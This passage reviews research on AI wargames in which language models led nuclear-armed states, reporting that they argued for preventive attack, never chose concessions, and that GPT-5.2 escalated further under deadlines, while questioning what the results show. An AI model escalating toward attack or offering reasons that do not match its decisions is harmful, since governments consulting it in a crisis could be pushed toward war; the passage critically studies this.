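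In every game between a declining power and a rising one, the models produced preventive arguments for acting before the balance of power changed. Payne reads this as support for power transition theory.

The evidence is weaker than a score of 100 percent suggests. One model, playing the rising power, wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", so the instructions supplied some of the urgency. A rising power normally has reason to wait, because its position will improve. The models may also have learned the theory from books and articles, and they may have given a reason for attacking without having decided to attack because of it.

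The models also never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering in any of the 21 games. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models behaved more aggressively than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne's results could therefore greatly overstate how often human leaders would attack. The game was also about how far to escalate in a crisis, so it cannot show whether a player would have paid for protection years earlier.

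One model, GPT-5.2, lost all its games against the other models when there was no time limit but won 75 percent of those with a deadline, where it escalated much further. This resembles the danger of a closing window, though Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, whose other features may have contributed.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame they ran in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Until researchers find out, an assessor cannot correct for the models' tendencies and should not use the results to estimate how likely human leaders are to attack. The simulations matter more directly if governments begin consulting such models in a crisis, because a model that always produces a reason to act now could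 make a short deadline more dangerous.
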